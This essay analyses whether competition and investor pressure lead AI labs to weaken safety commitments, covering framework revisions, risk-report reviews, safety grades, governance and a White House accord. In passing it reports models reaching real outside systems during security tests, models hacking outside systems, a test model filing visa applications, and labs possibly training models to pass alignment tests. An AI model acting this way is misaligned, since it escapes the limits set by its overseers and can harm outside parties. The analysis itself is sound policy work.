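OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases any model that could seriously help people cause severe harm. Under an exception added in 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

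This makes some sense for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model, so if an equally capable one is available without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little. The argument fails for models that might escape human control, because each lab's model adds its own risk. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%. OpenAI's summary of the exception doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the framework covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking.

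In the same update, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules outside the framework, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a bigger change, to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks as its models improve. The old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model's abilities outran those protections, but version 3.0 dropped that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

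In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that they could help someone build a weapon. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the studies finished. Anthropic also complained that governments had been slow to act, and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

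Anthropic put more weight on competition in other statements. An executive at the company told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 argues that a pause by one lab could make the world less safe, because the labs with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than Gan's model, in which a lab that slows down alone still lowers the danger somewhat. To conclude that a pause would make things worse, we must also believe that the lab's safety research or its influence on other labs reduces the danger by more than its own models add.

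Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. "Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has doubled the speed of AI progress.

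We would expect a lab that uses its lead to work on safety to behave this way, but leads between labs are rarely long enough. In November 2026, when Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach the threshold, OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model within about a week, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else was close. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, but only if every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk. If any of them can't, Anthropic says in its policy that it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

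Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic says it hasn't yet faced the situation it worries about, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals carried on. The revision is therefore clearer evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do than of any cut in its existing work. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to act on it.

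### What reviewers found at Anthropic

The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months and, in some cases, let outside experts review it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the second report raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. The failure of a safeguard is more troubling than a change of wording, but nothing in the ai.rud.is account connects the gap with haste. The public might never have heard of it without the new reports.

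The rating that rose is for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the evidence for the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

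The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say the company removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

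If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published in November, after its reviewers had seen much more private data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

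Several labs' models also gained access to real outside computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. People make more mistakes like this when they are in a hurry, but we would need to know whether someone skipped a check to meet a deadline before blaming haste here. Anthropic describes haste only after the incidents, when it wanted to disclose them quickly and so relied on a search that missed one.

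### Do labs that are behind take less care?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who fell behind seemed more willing to choose the unsafe option. If labs behave the same way, those with weaker models should have worse safety practices.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and sorted them into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, a C is worth 2 points and a D 1 point.

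| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only labs to have led Epoch's index recently, and they also have the three best safety scores. If capability and safety were unrelated, the chance of this would be one in 84. So the two are probably connected, but falling behind may not be what makes a lab careless.

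Leading labs have more money and staff, so they can more easily run tests, write policies and answer surveys. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, which favours labs that publish a lot. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. A lab might also attract better researchers because it takes safety seriously, and so build better models.

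Among the top three labs, the safety ranking didn't match the capability ranking. OpenAI's best model was about four points ahead of Anthropic's when the institute stopped collecting evidence, but Anthropic scored higher on safety. Among the labs that were behind, Meta's safety grade rose and xAI's fell.

A comparison between labs would also miss any pressure that affects them all. If the race led every lab to halve its safety work, their order in the table might not change. Changes in a lab's grade over time are more informative. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four had dropped, one had risen and three had the same grade. But a grade can also fall because the experts expect more as models become more powerful, or because they have different evidence.

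The institute's findings about particular promises are easier to interpret. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. The four labs include the three at the top of the capability rankings, so trying to catch up can't be the only reason for the retreat.

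### When safety pays

A lab can also gain from being careful. Ortutay reports that Anthropic courts business customers by presenting itself as the responsible AI company. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident could damage its reputation and business, even if another lab's model caused it.

A large valuation gives shareholders a lot to lose. Suppose a lab is worth $1.2 trillion, an accident would halve that value, and an extra month of testing would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The extra month is then worth $6 billion to shareholders. If the delay costs them $2 billion in lost sales, they should want the lab to wait, even if they don't care about anyone else.

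But if the delay also lets a rival take first place, and that lowers the lab's valuation by 1%, shareholders lose another $12 billion and should want the lab to release the model on time. Even a small reward for being first could outweigh their interest in avoiding an accident, and this calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

Customers' interests only partly match the public's, too. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus, and a drug company might pay to avoid one that blocks legitimate research. Safety as a selling point therefore encourages labs to make products reliable more than to prevent catastrophes.

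Customers and investors also find safety much harder to judge than capability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that labs may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers, and one of them moves 20 from safety to capability work. Its public benchmark scores may improve within months, while the extra danger may stay hidden for years. Investors who wanted to reward the more careful lab would struggle to tell which one it was.

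Labs have nevertheless made some expensive choices for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply to a critic, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed several decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business, including strong filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for a Californian safety law when AI regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

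Anthropic also refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. This suggests that competition doesn't always override safety, but both labs had just received a lot of bad publicity, so slowing down may also have protected their reputations.

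### Whose pressure is it?

Even where a lab has clearly become less careful, investors may not be the reason. Its managers may be worried about customers, or about a rival country, or they may believe that the world will be safer if their own lab leads. These motives would lead a lab to cut corners in different circumstances:

| Main source of pressure | Where we would expect the largest cuts |
|---|---|
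| Investors | At labs that need outside money, especially before a funding round |
| Customers | At labs losing business to a rival, however they are funded |
| Rivalry between states | When a foreign lab is catching up, or when a government asks for speed |
| Founders' belief that they must lead | Whenever the lead is in danger, even if money and customers are secure |

The need for outside money can't be the whole explanation. Google and Meta pay for their models largely from advertising, yet both weakened their safety pledges, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety document. Both companies have shareholders who might punish them for falling behind, though Mark Zuckerberg can ignore Meta's shareholders.

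The timing of OpenAI's funding is ambiguous evidence. Less than two weeks before the report about shorter testing, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion valuation, so it wasn't short of investors. But the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. This condition shows that investors can influence how a lab is run, although it had nothing to do with testing.

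Anthropic referred only indirectly to rivalry between states when it gave its reasons for revising its policy. It said that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. This may explain why Anthropic stopped expecting help from regulators, but it explains less well why a lab would hurry to release a model a week before an American competitor.

There is better evidence that founders believe they have to lead. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy is to show that a lab can build AI responsibly, and so raise the standard for everyone. He said this works much better if the company doing it "is at the frontier". Calvin also criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". People who believe this will want to stay ahead even if investors and customers don't care who is first. They may also sincerely believe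 that a weaker promise is safer.

Founders also have unusual power to act on this belief. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Other shareholders can't vote them out for being too cautious, but can sell their own shares. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff, but founders willing to accept this could still delay a release.

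In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". This supports the general worry about money, but financial incentives include sales and the employees' own shares as well as investment.

Amodei was more specific in a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025. He said the company would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators, because staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital. He gave the need for funding as his reason for relaxing a standard, but the standard was about whose money to accept, and he wanted the money because he already wanted Anthropic to be at the frontier.

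Anthropic has also told investors that being ahead would be profitable. A presentation it used to raise money in 2023 predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Investors who accept this argument have a reason to be disappointed if the lab slows down. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's 2026 prospectus plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, so that it sounds more like a normal company. If he is right, its managers seem to think that investors don't want to pay for much caution. But Ortutay reports that the prospectus spends 93 pages on risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, and presents Anthropic as founded largely to avoid AI's dangers.

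To separate these motives, we would need to know when each model finished training, when testers first got access, and when the lab released it. If a lab tested models for less time in the months before it raised money, even when no rival was about to release anything, investors would be the most likely cause. If testing got shorter only before rivals' releases, the cause could be customers, investors or the founders' wish to lead. We can compare Anthropic's testing before and after it went public in November 2026, but that won't settle the question alone, because investors began judging the company daily just as it raised enough money to depend less on their next investment.

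## Can the rewards for being first be reduced or delayed?

If a large extra reward for finishing first makes labs take risks, the most direct remedy is to reduce that reward or delay it until the risks have had time to show. Regulators and fund companies have tried both on fund managers, with mixed results.

### Remedies for fund managers

US law lets most mutual funds pay their advisers a performance fee only if the fee can fall as well as rise. Under this "fulcrum fee", which Congress allowed in 1970, an adviser who earns extra for beating an index by two points must lose the same amount for trailing it by two. Registered Funds Alert (2019), a law firm's newsletter, explains that lawmakers banned one-sided fees because such fees might tempt advisers to take "unnecessary risks".

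A fulcrum fee rises and falls in a straight line with the fund's return, so a wider spread of returns doesn't raise the average fee. But savers still put new money into the top funds, and the adviser still earns an ordinary fee on that money. The invented manager from earlier could earn a sure 8% on $100 million or bet on a coin toss between a gain of 17% and a loss of 5%. The new money that followed a win raised the manager's average pay from $1.08 million to $1.235 million.

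A fulcrum fee would give the manager 5% of any amount by which the original $100 million beats an index that returns 8%, and take back 5% of any shortfall. This would lower the manager's average pay from the bet by $100,000, but the bet would still pay better than playing safe. The fee rate would have to be almost 8% to change that, and a manager who lost the bet would then owe savers more than the whole ordinary fee.

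The evidence is also discouraging. *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2003) found that funds with incentive fees took more risk than other funds, and increased it after performing badly. They also picked shares well and attracted more new money. The study doesn't show that the fees caused the risk-taking, since confident managers may have been more willing to accept them, but the fees clearly didn't prevent it.

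Economic models differ on whether the rule makes sense. *Fee Speech* finds that one-sided fees lead to more risk-taking than fulcrum fees, while *On the Regulation of Fee Structures in Mutual Funds* finds that one-sided fees can lead to less volatility and better results for everyone. The rule affects few funds, because most charge a flat percentage of assets. Only 1.7% of American funds had incentive fees in 1999. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Clare, Motson and colleagues, 2014) simulated three kinds of fee and found a clear conflict between what suits managers and what suits investors. When the law lets managers choose, they overwhelmingly prefer a bonus with no matching penalty.

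Another remedy is to delay the bonus. European rules for retail funds generally require companies to hold back at least 40% of the variable pay of people who take important risks, for at least three years. If the results are bad, the company can cancel some of the money. This makes a lucky year less valuable to the manager, although the company still keeps the fees from any new savers. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) modelled similar rules for bankers and found that moderate delays can make them manage risk more carefully under some conditions, but that very long delays have the opposite effect.

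A lab could copy this by paying its executives in shares they can't sell until a model has been in use for several years. But AI changes so quickly that after three years the share price would depend mostly on newer models, and executives might still profit from a release that had harmed outsiders.

Managers can also invest in their own funds. The coin toss lowers the average return by two percentage points, so a manager with more than $7.75 million in the fund would lose more from the bet, on average, than the $155,000 it adds to their pay. Ma and Tang (2019) found that American managers who owned more of their funds took less risk.

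A fund manager who invests alongside the fund's savers shares their losses when a gamble fails. AI labs already apply this remedy in an extreme form, since many founders and employees have most of their wealth in the company's shares. But those shares expose them only to shareholders' losses, not to the harm a model does to everyone else, and make first place more valuable to them.

Some ratings deduct points for risk. Morningstar's star ratings, which cover at least three years, subtract a penalty roughly equal to the square of a fund's yearly volatility. In the earlier contest between three level managers, gambling was worthwhile as long as it lowered a manager's result by less than about a fifth of the gamble's standard deviation. A gamble with a standard deviation of ten percentage points adds a penalty of one point of return, but it would take nearly two to deter it. A twenty-point gamble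 adds four points, which is just enough. This rating would therefore discourage only very large gambles. Managers would also still compete to finish above a cutoff, because the top tenth of funds get five stars.

### Capping the prize

A cap on owners' gains limits the reward for coming first. In the earlier example, careful development made a lab worth 100, while rushing gave it a 40% chance of first place, worth 300, and an average value of 164. If the owners could keep no more than 120, rushing would be worth only 92 to them on average, and they would prefer careful development. Investors could still see which lab was ahead, but they would gain much less from backing the winner.

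OpenAI once had such a cap. When it set up a company in 2019 to take outside investment, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and said later investors would have lower limits. Anything above these limits would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

A cap this high only affects very early investors. Ignoring dilution, someone who bought in at a valuation of $1 billion would reach it when the company was worth $100 billion, while someone who bought in at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would reach it at $85 trillion. Even then, a cap changes a lab's choices only if its managers care less about the money above the limit. If OpenAI's managers valued a dollar for the non-profit as much as a dollar for investors, rushing would still be worth 164 to them.

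OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025. Investors in that year's $40 billion funding round had pressed for such a change. A lab that caps returns will probably find it harder to raise money if its rivals don't, so a cap becomes harder to keep as competition for capital increases.

Anthropic's founders have limited their own gains differently, by each pledging to give away 80% of their shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price, and would keep about $4 billion. But reducing every possible payoff to a fifth doesn't change which choice has the highest average payoff. A founder who stood to gain more from rushing than from being careful would still do better by rushing after the pledge, unless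 the extra billions have stopped mattering to them.

### Shielding managers from investors

Another approach leaves the reward for being first unchanged but protects the people who run the lab from investors who might demand that they pursue it. The argument that investment leads to riskier strategies depends on investors' preferences shaping a lab's strategy, and this protection prevents that.

Anthropic's 2026 filing divides control between its founders and a trust:

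- **The founders.** A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. This share elects three of the seven directors. If most founders can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust.** The trust elects the other four directors. It has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

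Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the board, even if they all vote together. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that selling more shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. Most other founders lose votes when they raise money, which gives them a reason to want a high valuation. A low valuation would still make Anthropic's founders poorer, but it wouldn't weaken their control.

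The arrangement doesn't guarantee caution, because founders who control the votes may want to race for their own reasons, as Mark Zuckerberg seems to have done at Meta. The trust could in theory restrain Anthropic's founders, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy. A board committee can also reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and says the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

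Outsiders have also found the trust hard to judge. Its governing agreement was still secret in early October, when loops (2026) described the trust in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and assumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also hadn't seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

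The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This power is more specific than any that Anthropic's trust is known to have. But Sam Altman or someone he chooses first decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to be willing to overrule the chief executive.

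The foundation also benefits from a higher valuation of OpenAI. Its 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion at the price investors paid in November 2026. It could spend that money on good causes, so its directors might sincerely think that a delay would do the world some harm. Many of the directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this conflict of interest by keeping the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board.

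OpenAI's history shows how hard such powers can be to use. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors pressured the company heavily, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a dispute about safety, so we can't infer from the episode whether employees would resist a pause for safety reasons. But they would still have money at stake in such a pause, and directors at any lab now know what may happen if they act against the staff's wishes.

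Both companies are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This helps protect directors from lawsuits if they delay a profitable model, but it doesn't force them to delay one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so someone harmed by a model can't sue on those grounds.

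### Does a shielded lab still need capital?

Control of the votes can stop investors from dismissing a lab's managers, but investors can still decline to buy shares. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. Any such effect didn't prevent a large sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

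Investors have accepted weak voting rights at many other technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after going public, shares in technology companies with more than one share class returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable shares, while shares in those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand shares with extra votes, so this doesn't mean that taking away investors' votes makes a company do better.

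Anthropic's cash protects it from investors' impatience much better during a bad quarter than during a long decline. It now has enough to survive several years without growth, so it could withstand a release that disappointed investors. But if a rival took half its customers, Anthropic would eventually have to ask investors for more money when they had the least confidence in it, and it would struggle to keep staff whose shares had lost value. OpenAI, which was still raising money from private investors in November, is less able to ignore investors' reactions.

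### Changing the rankings

A ranking could also make small leads less visible by showing a range of possible places for each lab, and a tie when the test can't separate two labs. The argument starts from the assumption that investors can tell who is ahead, and this would make it harder for them to do so.

Suppose two labs' scores are two points apart. One lab can play safe or take a gamble that moves its score up or down with a standard deviation of four points. The other lab's score stays the same. With ordinary ranks, the lab that finishes ahead gets the whole reward. With ranges, the two labs share it equally unless they finish more than four points apart. The table shows how much of the reward the lab choosing whether to gamble can expect.

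| Ranking and lab | Play safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranks, lab behind | 0% | 31% |
| Ordinary ranks, lab ahead | 100% | 69% |
| Ranges, lab behind | 50% | 38% |
| Ranges, lab ahead | 50% | 62% |

With ordinary ranks, the lab behind wants to gamble and the leader doesn't. With ranges, the leader wants to gamble because it has to pull further ahead to get the full reward, while the lab behind doesn't because it has a share of first place to lose. The temptation is weaker with ranges, because gambling gains the leader only 12 percentage points, compared with 31 for the lab behind under ordinary ranks.

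A vaguer public ranking works only if people treat the labs as equal. Epoch already publishes the uncertainty in its scores, but ProPakistani still reported Claude Fable 5's one-point lead as a victory. Large investors can also run their own tests, so a vaguer ranking might affect them less than it affects customers and journalists.

Limiting how many versions of a model a lab can test privately on Arena would make the published scores more accurate. In the earlier example, luck added 20 points to the score of the best of 27 identical versions, but with a limit of three it would add about eight. Arena could remove this advantage by publishing every version's score, though labs might then be less willing to test unfinished models there.

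This would reduce manipulation, but not the reward for coming first. It might even increase that reward, because investors have more reason to follow a ranking they can trust. A lab that could no longer easily gain a few points through manipulation might also try a riskier way to gain them.

Rankings could also show safety results beside capability scores, so that a careless lab no longer looked like the winner. Customers who cared only about capability could still ignore a separate safety score. If the ranking combined the two scores, its designers would have to decide how many points safety was worth. At the recent pace of progress, a lab that tests a model for two extra months falls about 2.3 points behind. The combined score would have to add at least that many points for the extra testing, or the lab would still rank higher by releasing early.

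There is no agreed way to measure how careful a lab is. A lab could train a model to pass the published safety tests, just as it can train one to please Arena's voters, and a safety ranking would then reward the lab for looking safe. Secret tests that change often would be harder to cheat on, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether they were fair.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, covering the harms its products might cause other people, including workers who lose skills because they rely on AI. This could help investors who want to avoid harmful companies. Others might read it and invest anyway, since most of the harms it described would fall on someone else.

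### Attaching conditions to the money

Investors could pay a lab in instalments, releasing each one only after an outside tester approved the lab's safety work. The lab could then get the money it needs to stay ahead only by being careful. Biotechnology investors do something similar when they hold back part of a company's funding until its drug passes a trial.

Large investors in AI already attach conditions to their funding, but none of the large agreements that the labs have made public ties an instalment to a safety result, though private contracts could contain such terms. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Google's promised funding also came with conditions, reportedly including revenue targets. If anything, these terms encourage faster growth.

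Some conditions on funding also no longer apply. Zinner explains that when Anthropic went public, Google paid it $10 billion and AMD paid it $2.5 billion of the money they had promised to provide later. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to receive that $12.5 billion. Investors who bought shares on the stock market can't impose new conditions, because they paid the full price at once.

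A safety condition would change a lab's behaviour only if the lab stood to lose a lot by failing it. In the example where rushing is worth 164 and care is worth 100, that loss would have to be more than 64 for the lab to choose care. When many investors want its shares, the lab could also easily turn down one who insists on extra testing and take money from a less demanding one.

Investors who own part of several labs have the best reason to insist anyway. If one lab takes customers from another, the investors' gain on one stake offsets much of their loss on the other, but a serious accident could reduce the value of both. Amazon and Google are in this position. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, and Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. But both companies sell computing power to labs, so slower development would reduce their sales. Their shares in Anthropic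 also carry no vote on general matters, so their influence comes mainly from contracts.

Investors can favour better labs without paying an extra reward for first place. This answers a fair objection they could raise to any of these measures, that capital should go to the most capable lab. If a billion dollars of chips would produce better models there than anywhere else, sending the money to a weaker lab wastes it. In the earlier comparison of two kinds of investor, the leader's valuation ended up eight points above its rival's in both cases, but only the investors who paid extra for being ahead gave the labs a reason to gamble.

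This answer is less convincing if first place is worth much more than second. A lab whose AI could do its own research might turn a lead of a few weeks into one of several years, and investors who ignored that possibility would give up profit. One investor ignoring it for the sake of safety would probably change little, because others would fund the leader.

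## Can shared rules limit risky conduct while the rewards remain?

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, but a rule that slows every lab equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so none of them loses customers to the others by slowing down.

Take the earlier example of two labs that can each develop a model carefully or rush, and suppose that first place is worth 150. One lab's value is then:

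| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 100 | 60 |
| Lab rushes | 104 | 97 |

Each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each is worth 97. If only one becomes careful, its value falls to 60 and its rival's rises to 104. If a rule makes both careful, each is worth 100, and outsiders are safer too. In the more detailed model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, restraint by one lab brings only about a quarter of the safety gain of a common rule.

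The rule still needs enforcing, because a lab that secretly rushes while its rival is careful gains 4. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to be more than 40 to make cheating unprofitable. With a first prize of 300, a cheating lab gains 64, so the fine would have to be more than 640, over twice what the winning lab is worth. At that prize, two rushing labs would be worth 142 each, compared with 100 each under the rule, so they would have no commercial reason to agree to the rule and a government would have to impose it.

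### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated a draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign.

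Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
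4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors follow detailed standards that took decades to develop. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to write some.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves room for the government to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

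The original text also had no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

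The board committees could make a difference because, under the accord, internal safety warnings should also reach independent directors, although the directors would still have to be willing to overrule the executives. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The auditors may not be fully independent, because each company hires its own. The companies also don't have to publish the audit results, so investors and customers can't easily favour a lab that did well.

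The accord doesn't limit how fast a lab develops its models, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. A lab could pass every audit and still release its next model as early as possible to take first place.

The accord also leaves investor pressure unchanged. Basu reports that, on the same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman seems to think public shareholders would make such decisions harder, yet OpenAI was seeking money from private investors at the time.

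A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it formally began work in October and has until February to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks but didn't discuss new laws. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, will build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This kind of reporting can reveal accidents, but it wouldn't reveal that a lab had halved its safety testing if no accident followed.

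### A limit on how capable models may be

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November 2026 by proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

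A limit like this would change what labs compete for. Labs at the limit would be roughly level, and gambling on a more capable model would gain them little until they could release it. The first lab to show that its safeguards were good enough could move ahead, so some of the reward for being first would go to safety work. But labs would also have a reason to exaggerate their safeguards and make their models look less capable than they are.

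OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigns to each word before that word appears. Writing pᵢ for the probability given to the i-th word, and N for the number of words:

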